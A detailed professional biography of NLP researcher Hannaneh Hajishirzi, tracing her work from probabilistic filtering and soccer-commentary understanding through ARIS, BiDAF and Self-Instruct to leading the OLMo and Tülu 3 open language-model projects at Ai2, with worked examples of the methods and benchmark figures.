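# Hannaneh Hajishirzi: A Professional Biography

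## Education and first research, from Sharif to Disney Research (to 2013)

Hannaneh (Hanna) Hajishirzi is an Iranian-American computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how to get computers to interpret and produce human language. She is a professor at the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science and Engineering (the Allen School). Her best-known work comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a separate nonprofit research institute in Seattle that is also named after Paul Allen. At Ai2 she co-led OLMo, a series of language models, and Tülu, a series of recipes, datasets and models for the later stage of training. In March 2026, she was reported to be joining Microsoft's Superintelligence team while keeping her university post.

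A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Given "The capital of Iran is", it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and a good model puts most of that probability on "Tehran". The predictions depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. Pre-training sets the weights by going through an enormous body of raw text, comparing each prediction with the piece that actually comes next, and adjusting them to make that piece slightly more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not much else. Given a question, it may produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and refuse harmful requests, usually through example answers and then through rewards for good ones.

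Developers differ in how much of a model they release. An open-weight model has public weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it, but its training data and code may or may not be public. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code, evaluation tools and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Ai2 releases its models this way, as the Seattle news site GeekWire described in a December 2024 profile of Hajishirzi. The difference matters most to researchers. If they suspect that a model did well on a test because the questions were in its training text, they can search that text if the model is fully open. With only the weights, they have to infer whether the questions were there from the model's behaviour.

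### From Sharif to Illinois

Hajishirzi trained in an older style of AI, built on logic and probability. She grew up in Iran and earned her bachelor's degree at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, in computer engineering according to the Allen School (2018) and in "computer science and engineering" according to GeekWire. She was first interested in theory, specifically discrete mathematics, graph theory and efficient code, but a robotics competition changed that. "We didn't succeed, but it was an interesting real-world application," she told GeekWire, recalling the experience of seeing algorithms and data structures control a robot's movement.

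At 20 she moved to the United States for a doctorate in computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where she focused on AI under the supervision of Eyal Amir. The other members of her committee were Dan Roth and Julia Hockenmaier, both NLP researchers, and Erik T. Mueller of IBM's Watson Research Center.

Hajishirzi's doctorate dates from 2011. The university repository's record for the thesis, *Action-centered reasoning for probabilistic dynamic domains* (2012), gives December 2011 as the graduation date and 2011 as the copyright year. *Hannaneh Hajishirzi*, a biography from Washington's electrical engineering department (UW ECE), gives 2012, which probably reflects the repository's online issue date of 6 February 2012. Some listings end the thesis title with "systems", but the repository has "domains".

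### Tracking a world with an unknown start

The dissertation is about filtering, which means estimating the probable current state of a system when the actions that changed it are known but its initial state is uncertain. Filtering comes up in planning and robotics, and in reading a story, where the reader has to work out who has what after each sentence. The dissertation uses logic to describe what each action does and probability to describe the uncertainty.

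The difficulty is that a world described by *n* true-or-false facts has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states, which is more than a billion for just thirty facts. The usual solution is a Bayesian network, a graph that records which facts depend directly on which others. When few facts depend on each other, the network stays small, and the probability of any state is a product of terms that each involve only a few facts. But Hajishirzi and Amir explained in 2010, in *Reasoning about Deterministic Actions with Probabilistic Prior and Application to Stochastic Filtering*, that actions make the facts correlated after a few steps, even if the facts began independent and every action is entirely predictable. The standard method then needs a representation that grows exponentially with the number of facts. Some rival methods instead traced each question back to the starting state, and had to repeat this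 whenever a new action arrived.

Hajishirzi and Amir kept the shape and numbers of the starting network but changed what its nodes stand for. For each original fact, they used logical filtering, a procedure Amir had published with Stuart Russell in 2003, to work out which present states the system could have reached if that fact was true at the start. A logical formula describing those states becomes the new node.

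The paper's own example is a robot on a grid of two rows and two columns, each numbered 0 and 1. The paper leaves the probabilities as symbols, so the numbers here are only for illustration. Say the robot starts in row 1 with probability 0.6 and, independently, in column 1 with probability 0.3. Then it makes one move, which sends each square to a different square. (The rule printed in the paper would send two squares to the same place; the mapping below is the one that its formulas use.)

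| Starting square (row, column) | Probability | Square after the move |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | (0,1) |
| (0,1) | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | (1,0) |
| (1,0) | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | (1,1) |
| (1,1) | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | (0,0) |

After the move, row and column are no longer independent. The robot is in row 1 with probability 0.54 and in column 1 with probability 0.70. Multiplying these gives 0.378, but the true probability of (1,1) is 0.42. This mismatch is a small problem with two facts, but storing all the correlations among fifty is infeasible.

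With the new nodes, a robot that started in row 1 must be on (1,1) or (0,0), so "it started in row 1" now means "its row number equals its column number". Similarly, "it started in column 1" now means "it is in column 0". These two statements *are* independent, and they keep their old probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. On square (1,1) the first is true and the second is false, so the probability that the robot is there is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which we can calculate without a table of correlations.

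Some actions lead to the same state from two different ones. Switching on a light, for example, leaves it on whether or not it was on before. The algorithm then adds the probabilities of the possible starting states. If the robot ends on (1,1) from either square in row 1, that square gets 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.60. Finally, the method rules out every state that conflicts with the observations and rescales the remaining probabilities. If a sensor reports column 1 after the move in the table, only (0,1) and (1,1) remain, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6.

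The method saves time only if the formulas stay short. Hajishirzi and Amir showed that, for one-to-one actions that change at most two facts, the running time grows with the number of actions times *n*<sup>2</sup>, whereas the standard method's grows exponentially in *n*. They obtained a similar speedup for actions written in STRIPS, a common planning format that lists what must be true before an action and what the action changes, provided that the starting network is not too interconnected. Computing the exact probability of an arbitrary statement about the world, rather than of one complete state, can still be infeasible because many states may satisfy the statement. They proposed sampling for those cases.

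Actions can also fail. In the paper's example, the robot stays where it was in one of every five attempts to move. Hajishirzi and Amir had published a method in 2008 that handled such failures by sampling possible histories, each with a definite outcome for every uncertain action, and then reasoning about each history as a series of predictable actions. The 2010 paper put the new algorithm inside that method and tested it on "depots", a problem from international planning competitions, with 50 runs at each sample size. The new version ran much faster than the old one on long sequences without losing accuracy, and both came much closer to the exact answer than sequential Monte Carlo, a standard sampling technique, did with the same number of samples. The test covered only one planning problem, but the speedup also follows from the analysis, since the old sampler's computation grew with the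 square of the sequence length and the new one's grows in proportion to it.

### Reading soccer commentary

The dissertation applied these ideas to predicting when web pages change, to determine which ones a search engine's crawler should revisit. It also applied them to understanding narratives, a task closer to her later career.

In *Reasoning about RoboCup Soccer Narratives* (2012), Hajishirzi worked with Hockenmaier, Mueller and Amir, a group that included her adviser and two members of her committee. The task was to match each of 1,872 English comments with an event such as a pass, a steal or a bad pass. The comments came from four championship games in RoboCup's simulation league, where the players are programs. Instead of labelled examples, they used knowledge that commentators usually leave listeners to infer, such as the fact that a player who shoots must have had the ball. They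 wrote down by hand what each of 16 event types requires and what it changes. For example, a kick requires that the player hold the ball, and afterwards the player does not.

To start training, the program drew ten candidate events for each sentence and marked a candidate as plausible if it could happen in the current state of play and its name was spelled much like a word in the sentence. It trained a simple classifier on these rough guesses, used the classifier to correct them, and repeated the cycle until the classifier stopped changing. On a new game, it looked for the sequence of events with the best total score, subtracting a penalty for any event that could not have happened at that point.

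The program matched 77.9% of comments correctly. The best earlier system, which had learned from comments paired with a log of the real events, reached 70.3%, or 73.4% when Hajishirzi and colleagues gave it the same rules. Picking at random among the events that involve as many players as the sentence names reached 64.8% without rules or learning. Adding the hand-written rules raised that to 67.7%, and the larger gain came when the program also learned. On the 2004 game, however, the older system with the added rules did better, 79.8% to 76.9%. The new method required descriptions of 16 kinds of event, which is far less work than labelling every sentence. The program also improved on its crude start, learning that "Purple10 kicks to Purple11" describes a pass, although the word "kicks" suggests a kick.

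The method assumed that comments follow the order of play and that each describes at most one event. In *Semantic Understanding of Professional Soccer Commentaries* (2012), Hajishirzi, Rastegari and colleagues turned to professional matches and loosened the second assumption, matching a sentence with a group of events where that fitted better. Jessica Hodgins, a co-author, also worked with Hajishirzi at Disney.

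### Children and a cartoon turtle

After Illinois, Hajishirzi held a postdoctoral position at Disney Research in Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. Her work there again involved inferring what is happening from incomplete evidence, in this case the noise of a group of small children. An animated character that talks with them has to detect when a child is speaking to it. If it misses a remark, the child has to repeat it. If it responds when friends are whispering to each other about what to choose, they lose the chance to choose for themselves.

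For *Using Group History to Identify Character-directed Utterances in Multi-child Interactions*, Hajishirzi, Lehman and Hodgins recorded six adults and 27 children aged four to ten, in groups of up to four. The participants played two games hosted by Oliver, a cartoon turtle, and Manny, a bear. They chose objects for a short film in one game and dressed a girl in odd clothes in the other. A hidden human operator interpreted the children's speech and triggered the characters' responses. Two people labelling the same stretches of speech agreed 94% of the time on whether a child was addressing a character, so the recordings contained cues for identifying such speech.

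Where a child was looking was a weak cue to who they were talking to. The game board was so absorbing that children faced the screen during 82% of the remarks they meant for someone else. Mentioning an object on the board was not decisive either, since the players also argued about the objects among themselves.

The researchers therefore cut the recordings into half-second slices and trained several classifiers, each using different information. The most basic used only the child's speech, pitch, loudness, head turns and gestures in a single slice, and whether the character had just asked for a response. It caught 82.3% of speech to the characters but correctly ignored only 60.4% of the rest. The best model also used the recent behaviour of the child and everyone else in the group, plus a short list of words such as greetings and question words. It caught slightly more speech to the characters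 (85.9%) and correctly ignored much more of the rest (78.6%). Hajishirzi and colleagues tested each model on children whose data it had not seen in training, but people had marked the speech, gestures and head turns by hand. A working character would have to detect these with sensors, and would presumably do worse.

Hajishirzi, Lehman and Hodgins (2012) published their paper in July 2012 at SIGDIAL, the dialogue research conference, and Hajishirzi's UW ECE biography lists a best paper award from that year's conference. The biography dates her postdoctoral position to 2013, which is too late. *Addressee Identification of Speech in Small Groups of Children and Adults* (Hajishirzi and Lehman, 2013), a Disney patent application on the same problem, was published in September 2013 but filed on 2 March 2012, and it lists her address as Pittsburgh. According to the Allen School, she joined the University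 of Washington as a research scientist in 2012. *Hanna Hajishirzi*, an alumni page from the Siebel School at Illinois, says the postdoc lasted a year. If that was a full year and ended in 2012, it must have begun by December 2011, around the time she graduated.

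## Professor at the University of Washington: posts, research and honours (from 2014)

Hajishirzi's first job at the University of Washington, as a research scientist in electrical engineering, was not a faculty post. She became a research assistant professor in the same department in 2015. (GeekWire has her as a professor from 2014, but the Allen School wrote in 2018 that she had joined the faculty three years before.)

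A research professor at an American university mainly does research, usually on a salary funded largely by grants, and normally has no path to tenure. Hajishirzi also taught, giving courses or guest lectures on subjects from introductory AI to digital signal processing. She advised doctoral students in computer science, where she was an adjunct professor. At Washington, an adjunct professor is one whose main post is in another department, not a part-time teacher.

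In 2018 Hajishirzi's main appointment moved from UW ECE to the Allen School, where she joined the full-time faculty as an assistant professor. UW ECE then listed her as an adjunct. She became an associate professor in 2022 and a full professor in 2025. She has held the Torode Family professorship since at least 2023, when the Siebel School called her a "Torode Family Associate Professor". Her web page also lists an adjunct post in linguistics.

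Her research group, H2Lab, works on NLP and generative AI, and publishes its data, code and models. According to its website, its models had been downloaded more than 10 million times as of 2025. The earliest doctoral defences listed in H2Lab's *News* are those of Rik Koncel-Kedziorski and Yi Luan in spring 2019. Hajishirzi also advised some students jointly with colleagues. According to a University of Washington list of graduates, she and Luke Zettlemoyer co-advised Bhargavi Paranjape, who went to Meta, and Sewon Min, who became an assistant professor at Berkeley. Another member of the lab, Akari Asai, won a 2025 dissertation award from two AI societies for work on language models that look up documents before they answer.

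Over these years Hajishirzi's research moved from programs built for one task to models that attempt any task a user describes. Three papers show this change. She was not the lead author of any of them, and two of the lead authors were her doctoral students.

### Arithmetic from verbs (2014)

The first paper, *Learning to Solve Arithmetic Word Problems with Verb Categorization* (Hosseini, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2014), introduced ARIS, a system for the addition and subtraction problems that American children meet in third to fifth grade. Mohammad Javad Hosseini, also at Washington, was the lead author and Hajishirzi the second. Like her dissertation, the paper treats a text as a series of actions that change the state of a small world. In the soccer work, she and her colleagues had written down by hand what each kind of event does, whereas ARIS learned it.

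ARIS divides the world into containers, usually people or places, that hold countable things. It sorts verbs into seven categories by their effect on the number of things in each container. A verb with one container can indicate the number in it (observation), raise it (positive) or lower it (negative). A verb with two containers can move things from the second to the first, as "borrowed" does (positive transfer), or from the first to the second, as "gave" does (negative transfer). A verb with two containers can also raise the number in both (construct) or lower it in both (destroy).

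In the paper's main example, Liz has 9 black kittens and gives some to Joan. Joan now has 11, and Liz has 5 left, 3 of them with spots. The task is to work out how many kittens Joan got.

| Step in the story | Category | Liz | Joan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liz had 9 | Observation | 9 | not yet mentioned |
| Liz gave some to Joan | Negative transfer | 9 − *x* | *j* + *x* |
| Joan has 11 | Observation | 9 − *x* | 11 |
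| Liz has 5 left | Observation | 5 | 11 |

Here *x* is the number of kittens that changed hands and *j* is the number Joan had before. The program assigns the 3 spotted kittens to an unknown container, where they affect nothing. It matches the question to the second step because Joan is the receiver there and "get" is the opposite of "give". Then it looks for a container whose number is first an expression in *x* and then a known figure. Liz's container goes from 9 − *x* to 5, so *x* = 4. Joan's total alone can't determine *x*, because *j* + *x* = 11 has two unknowns.

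ARIS learned the categories by training a classifier to predict whether a verb raises or lowers the number in each container. The classifier's features were the verb's similarity in meaning to 21 common verbs, its broad class in the dictionary database WordNet, and how it fitted into the grammar of the sentence. Because the verb itself was not a feature, ARIS could also predict the effect of verbs missing from its training problems. When a story left out information, ARIS filled it in as if nothing unusual had happened. For example, if workers cut down 13 walnut trees and the last trees mentioned were in the park, ARIS placed the 13 in the park too.

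Hosseini and colleagues collected 395 problems from two educational websites, in three sets, and tested ARIS on each set after training it on the other two. ARIS solved 77.7% of the problems, while an earlier method that matched problems to equation templates solved 64.0%. Nate Kushman, who had led the work on the template method, was also a co-author of this paper. ARIS's advantage depended on the test problems being unlike the training problems. When the researchers mixed the three sets together, the template method solved slightly more, 81.8% to 79.5%, and it could also handle multiplication, division and simultaneous equations.

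The importance of the verbs also varied between problem sets. On one set, a baseline that treated every verb as an increase scored 71.4%, close to ARIS's 75.0%. On the set with the most irrelevant detail, the baseline scored 23.7% and ARIS 74.4%. Even with every verb correctly sorted by hand, ARIS would have solved only 84.0% of the problems. Many of the remaining failures were on problems that required knowledge no verb supplies. For example, solving a problem about a school that played 12 games and won 4 may require knowing that it lost the others.

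Hajishirzi later led GeoS, which the Allen School describes as the first automated system for solving geometry word problems. It read both the diagram and the text, and answered SAT geometry questions about as well as the average American 11th-grader.

### BiDAF: attention in both directions (2016)

In ARIS, people decided what a container was and which seven things a verb could do. *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) left such decisions to a neural network, BiDAF, which reads a passage and a question and marks the part of the passage that answers the question. Minjoon Seo, the lead author, did most of the work as an intern at Ai2. He was a doctoral student advised by Hajishirzi, Ali Farhadi and Oren Etzioni, according to Facebook Research's *Minjoon Seo*. Hajishirzi is the last author, and the Allen School credits her with leading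 the project.

BiDAF first turns each word into a vector, a list of 200 numbers that reflects the word's spelling, its usual meaning and the words around it. Call the vector of the *t*-th passage word *h<sub>t</sub>* and that of the *j*-th question word *u<sub>j</sub>*. The model scores how relevant the two words are to each other:

*S<sub>tj</sub>* = *w* · [*h<sub>t</sub>* ; *u<sub>j</sub>* ; *h<sub>t</sub>* ∘ *u<sub>j</sub>*]

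The semicolons join the three lists end to end, and ∘ multiplies two lists number by number. The model multiplies each of the resulting 600 numbers by a learned weight from *w* and adds up the products.

Suppose the passage is "Lovelace died in 1852" and the question is "When did Lovelace die?" The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Passage word | When | did | Lovelace | die | Highest |
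|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| died | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1852 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Attention from passage to question works along the rows. For each passage word, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For "1852", the weights are 76% on "When", 4% on "did" and 10% on each of the other two words. The model uses these weights to average the question vectors, and the result marks "1852" as relevant to a "when" question.

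Attention from question to passage uses the highest scores, which are in the last column. Softmax turns them into weights of 57% for "Lovelace", 21% each for "died" and "1852", and 1% for "in". The weighted average of the passage vectors summarizes the parts that matter to the question, and the model attaches a copy of it to every passage word. Later layers process these enriched words and give each one a probability of starting the answer and a probability of ending it. For each stretch of text, BiDAF multiplies the first word's start probability by the last word's end probability, and it picks the stretch with the highest product.

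Earlier models often compressed the whole passage into one vector at the attention stage. BiDAF kept a separate vector for every word, so it lost less information.

The product term in the formula allows different passage words to put different weights on the question. Without it, the score is the sum of a number that depends only on the passage word and a number that depends only on the question word. The passage word's number is the same all along a row, so it cancels out in the softmax, and every passage word gets identical weights on the question. When Seo and colleagues removed the term, the share of answers that exactly matched a human one fell from 68.0% to 59.5%, close to the 57.2% they got after replacing passage-to-question attention with a plain average. Removing question-to-passage attention lowered the share less, to 63.6%.

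The main test was SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. An ensemble of 12 BiDAF models matched a human answer exactly on 73.3% of the hidden test questions, the best result on the public leaderboard in early December 2016. A single BiDAF model got 68.0%, just behind a Microsoft Research Asia model with 68.4%. In half of a sample of 50 errors, only the start or end of the answer was wrong, such as "1 to 7" instead of "articles 1 to 7".

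With a small change to its last layer, the same design also beat earlier single models at filling in names missing from summaries of news stories. This made it more general than ARIS, but it still needed separate training for each task and could only select words from the given text. By 2020 Hajishirzi had co-authored *UnifiedQA*, led by Daniel Khashabi, which used one system to answer questions in several formats.

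### Self-Instruct: a model that writes its own exercises (2022)

In 2020 Hajishirzi still wanted a representation that would combine "the best features of deep neural models and symbolic formalisms", as she put it in the Allen School's *Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Yin Tat Lee named 2020 Sloan Research Fellows*. The third paper, *Self-Instruct* (2022), has no symbolic part. In it, Wang, Kordi and colleagues taught GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had only been pre-trained, to follow instructions. The lead author, Yizhong Wang, was a doctoral student of Hajishirzi and Noah Smith, and Hajishirzi is again the last author.

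Researchers already knew that a model learns to follow instructions if it trains on enough examples of instructions and good responses. Hajishirzi had worked on such examples with Swaroop Mishra, Khashabi and Chitta Baral. But having people write the examples is expensive, and researchers who write them tend to choose tasks studied in NLP. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 write most of the examples instead.

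They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with one instruction and one worked example. The program then repeated four steps:

1. It showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six by people and two that the model had written earlier, and had it continue with new ones.
2. It asked GPT-3 whether each new task was a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. It had GPT-3 write examples. For most tasks the model wrote an input and then the answer. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first, because otherwise it favoured one label. Asked for sentences to check for grammatical errors, for instance, it mostly wrote correct ones.
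4. It threw out instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones, tasks that involved images, duplicates, and examples that gave different answers to the same input. The surviving tasks joined the pool for the next round.

This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on them. One author checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions made sense but only 58% of the answers were right. The instruction, input and answer were all valid in 54% of cases.

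Training on it still raised GPT-3's score for overlap with the reference answers on 119 unfamiliar NLP tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations and private user data, scored 40.8 in the version the researchers used for comparison. The jump was partly due to how badly the original GPT-3 did. It rambled and failed to stop after answering, and a much smaller model without instruction training scored 25.7. The gains on this test also levelled off after a few hundred instructions, which suggests that much of what GPT-3 learned there was to answer and then stop.

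A second test is better evidence of a broader ability. The researchers wrote 252 requests that users might plausibly make, on subjects such as email and programming, and rated the responses themselves. When responses with minor flaws were counted as acceptable, the new model was 5 percentage points behind the same version of InstructGPT and well ahead of GPT-3 models trained on existing public datasets. OpenAI's newer versions of InstructGPT did better still.

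More data of the same kind added little beyond about 16,000 instructions, but better answers helped. When Wang and colleagues had a newer InstructGPT rewrite all the answers, the model trained on them improved by 10 points, though this was no longer self-instruction because a stronger model supplied the answers. Wang and colleagues also warned that self-instruction could amplify a model's social biases and might work best for large models, which few academic groups could afford to run.

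The paper's later version lists several follow-ups from 2023, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) still cites the paper. It led Hajishirzi towards post-training, the subject of her Tülu work at Ai2.

### Honours

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | What it recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Allen Distinguished Investigator | Paul G. Allen Family Foundation | Her work on understanding diagrams |
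| 2018 or 2019 | Allen Distinguished Investigator | Allen philanthropic programme | Her work on representation and reasoning in NLP |
| 2020 | Sloan Research Fellowship | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | Creativity, leadership and research by early-career scientists |
| 2020 | Rising Star Faculty Award | Intel | Early-career faculty; ten recipients |
| 2021 | CAREER award | National Science Foundation (NSF) | Junior faculty who combine research and teaching |
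| 2023 | Early Career Academic Achievement Alumni Award | Siebel School, Illinois | Academic achievement by a graduate |
| 2024 | Uncommon Thinker | GeekWire | Five innovators in the Seattle region |
| 2025 | Fellow | Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) | Contributions to NLP research |

The dates of two of these awards are uncertain. Hajishirzi's page lists one Allen award, in 2018, but H2Lab's news log lists two, in December 2014 and March 2019, each for a different project. The earlier one fits the Allen School's account of an award for teaching computers to interpret diagrams with methods borrowed from child education. Her page dates the Intel award to 2019, while the log dates it to 8 October 2020. The log is probably right, since it gives exact days.

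The CAREER award is a research grant as well as an honour. Hajishirzi's project, "Knowledge-rich neural text comprehension and reasoning", was about programs that find and combine evidence from very different sources, then draw conclusions in a way that people can inspect. The Allen School (2021) gave two examples: working out what percentage of Washington state's budget had gone to education over 20 years, and checking a claim that a particular drug stops the COVID-19 virus from infecting certain lung cells. The programs also had to cope with new subjects where training data is scarce, and with changes in language. She pointed out that scientists' vocabulary for COVID-19 might shift as they learned more about it. Georgetown University's *CS Colloquium* announced a talk with the same title, in which she presented algorithms for question answering and fact checking.

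Companies also supported her research. Google gave her faculty awards in 2015, for work on math word problems, and in 2018, for work on answering questions on any subject in real time. She also received awards from Bloomberg and Amazon in 2017, Samsung in 2018 and Facebook in 2020. She shared the Facebook award with her student Sachin Mehta for work on AI that runs on small devices.

In 2024, GeekWire named Hajishirzi an Uncommon Thinker and planned to honour her at its gala on 12 December. Her own page lists her as a finalist for a separate GeekWire award that year, innovator of the year. OLMo won a third, Innovation of the Year, according to *Awards and Honors*, a page by one of her OLMo co-authors.

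The ACL, the main scholarly society for NLP, announced her and ten others as fellows on 10 December 2025. Her citation covers question answering, scientific applications, AI that works with more than text, and "fully open language models". The Allen School's *Faculty Honors & Awards* lists 2026 prizes for two of her colleagues but none for her.

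## Leading open language models at Ai2 (2018 to early 2026)

Hajishirzi joined Ai2 in 2018 while keeping her university post. The Org, a website of company staff profiles, lists her positions at Ai2 as AI fellow, senior research manager and senior director of NLP research. The dates of her promotions are unclear, but she was a senior director by February 2024, and her own page later gives her title as senior research director. Her husband, Ali Farhadi, became Ai2's chief executive in July 2023.

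She led OLMo and Tülu with Noah Smith, her Allen School colleague, who had the same title at Ai2. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Noah Smith*, the two co-directed OLMo, and GeekWire wrote that they co-managed the team behind both projects. Smith told GeekWire that during the work on Tülu 3 she rallied the team around beating a rival model, which he would only call "X", and mentioned the goal on days when it would motivate people. "Some people bring chaos," he said. "Hanna brings order." Dozens of people built each model, so the results are the work of the teams she led.

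### OLMo (February 2024)

*OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) presented models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights (1B and 7B). Their training text came from Dolma, an Ai2 collection of about 2.7 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). Web pages made up about four fifths of Dolma, and the rest was code, Reddit posts, academic papers, books and Wikipedia. The 1B model trained on 2 trillion tokens and the 7B model on 2.46 trillion.

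Ai2 released the weights, Dolma, the training and evaluation code, the training logs and more than 500 checkpoints. It also released tools that show which text a model was trained on at each step. Researchers could therefore measure how training on a particular set of documents changed a model by comparing the checkpoints from before and after.

In February 2024 the 7B OLMo model averaged 69.3% on eight tests of common sense and simple science. Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model of the same size, scored 70.5%, and Pythia, an older model with public training data, scored 63.0%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, OLMo scored only 28.3%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Post-training with an earlier Tülu recipe raised its MMLU score to 46.2% and cut its share of toxic responses, on a test designed to provoke them, from 81.4% to 1.7%.

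### Tülu 3 (November 2024)

Post-training made a large difference to OLMo, but companies kept their best methods for it private. In November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had public post-training data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) provided a complete post-training recipe, with the data and code. The team applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and later to the 405-billion version.

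The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict good answers to requests. Lambert and colleagues used 939,344 requests. Some came from real users and others from GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, which also wrote many of the answers. As in Self-Instruct, a model that writes its own exercises tends to produce repetitive ones, so the researchers had GPT-4o write problems from the viewpoints of about 250,000 invented people. They also searched the data for test questions and removed 11.3% of one mathematics collection as a result.

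Next comes preference tuning, which is useful when a request has no single right answer but some answers are better than others. Tülu and other models answered the same requests, and a language model judged which answers were better. The researchers then trained Tülu on pairs of a chosen answer *c* and a rejected answer *r*, using a version of direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, training tries to raise this quantity:

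σ( *β* × [ log(*p*(*c*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*c*)) / |*c*| − log(*p*(*r*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*r*)) / |*r*| ] )

*p* is the probability the model now gives an answer, *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability it gave before this stage, and |*c*| and |*r*| are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers in tokens. The constant *β* was 5 in the final runs, and the function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start *p* equals *p*<sub>0</sub>, so both logarithms are 0 and the quantity is 0.5. It rises as the chosen answer becomes more probable than it was and the rejected one less probable. Dividing by length keeps long answers from counting more just because they have more tokens. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gave slightly lower scores and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one.

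The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), used for tasks where a program can check the answer. The model writes a response, the program checks it, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. About half of the roughly 30,000 requests were mathematics problems. The rest had requirements that are easy to check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs.

In an invented example, the problem is "A baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls and sells 20. How many are left?" The program extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 16. The reward is 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. The method then subtracts a penalty to keep the model close to what it was at the start of this stage. The penalty is a constant, 0.05 for the final 8B model, times the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the response has become. If a correct response is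 now 7.4 times more probable, the penalty is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, and the response receives 9.9. An incorrect one with the same penalty receives −0.1. Since the program checks only the final number, bad reasoning that happens to reach 16 gets the same reward as good reasoning.

The 8B model's scores after each stage were:

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
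| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of all 12 scores | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |

Most of the improvement after fine-tuning came from preference tuning. RLVR left the 70B model's average unchanged at 76.2, but it raised the 405B model's from 79.6 to 80.7, mainly by improving its performance in mathematics.

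In November 2024, Tülu 3 70B had an average benchmark score of 76.2, ahead of Claude 3.5 Haiku (75.3), Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 70B (74.1), Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B (72.8) and GPT-4o mini (69.6). The lead over Qwen is doubtful. Qwen scored 34.2 on one reading test where Llama scored 77.0, and Lambert and colleagues noted that many of the lowest scores came from answers in the wrong format. If Qwen had matched Llama on that test, its average would have been about 76.4. Among the smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B scored higher than Tülu 3 8B, 66.5 to 65.1.

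About 111,000 of the fine-tuning requests were for safety. They included openly harmful requests, harmful requests in disguise, and harmless ones that looked harmful, which taught the model not to refuse too much. When the researchers left this data out, the 8B model's safety score after fine-tuning fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills hardly changed, so the safety data did little to make the model less useful. Later training stages lowered the safety score, as the table shows, but the final 85.5 was still well above the 75.2 of Meta's post-trained 8B model. For other skills, the team held back some tests during development to check that it had not simply tuned the recipe to the tests it was using. It had no such test for safety, so the safety scores are weaker evidence of how the models would handle new kinds of attack.

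"We don't leverage any closed datasets," Hajishirzi said of the 405B version, according to a forum post, *Ai2 releases Tülu 3, a fully open-source model*. This was true of the post-training data, which Ai2 published. But Tülu 3 applied an open recipe to Llama 3.1, an open-weight model whose pre-training data Meta has not released, so the resulting model was not fully open.

### OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 (November 2024 to December 2025)

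With OLMo 2, Ai2 applied the Tülu 3 recipe to models whose pre-training data was also public. The OLMo series grew as follows:

| Series | First release | Sizes | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | February 2024 | 1B, 7B | 2 trillion; 2.46 trillion |
| OLMo 2 | November 2024; 32B in March 2025 | 7B, 13B, 32B | 4.05 trillion; 5.6 trillion; 6.6 trillion |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 7B, 32B | Up to 5.9 trillion, then 150 to 200 billion in later stages |

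Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, split pre-training into two stages. The first stage used mostly web text and took at least 90% of the computation. The second, called "mid-training", used a smaller mix of better web pages, academic papers and mathematics problems, many of them machine-written. The researchers repeated mid-training with the text in different orders and averaged the resulting weights. They also removed documents with long runs of repetition, which can make training unstable. Ai2 again released the weights, data, code and logs, this time with thousands of checkpoints.

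Pre-training the 32B model took about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, based on a common estimate of six operations per weight per token. The Decoder's *OLMo 2 32B sets a new standard for true open-source LLMs* reported that the model needed a third of the computing used for similar models such as Qwen 2.5 32B. It also reported that OLMo 2 32B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, though these were OpenAI's cheaper models, not its best at the time.

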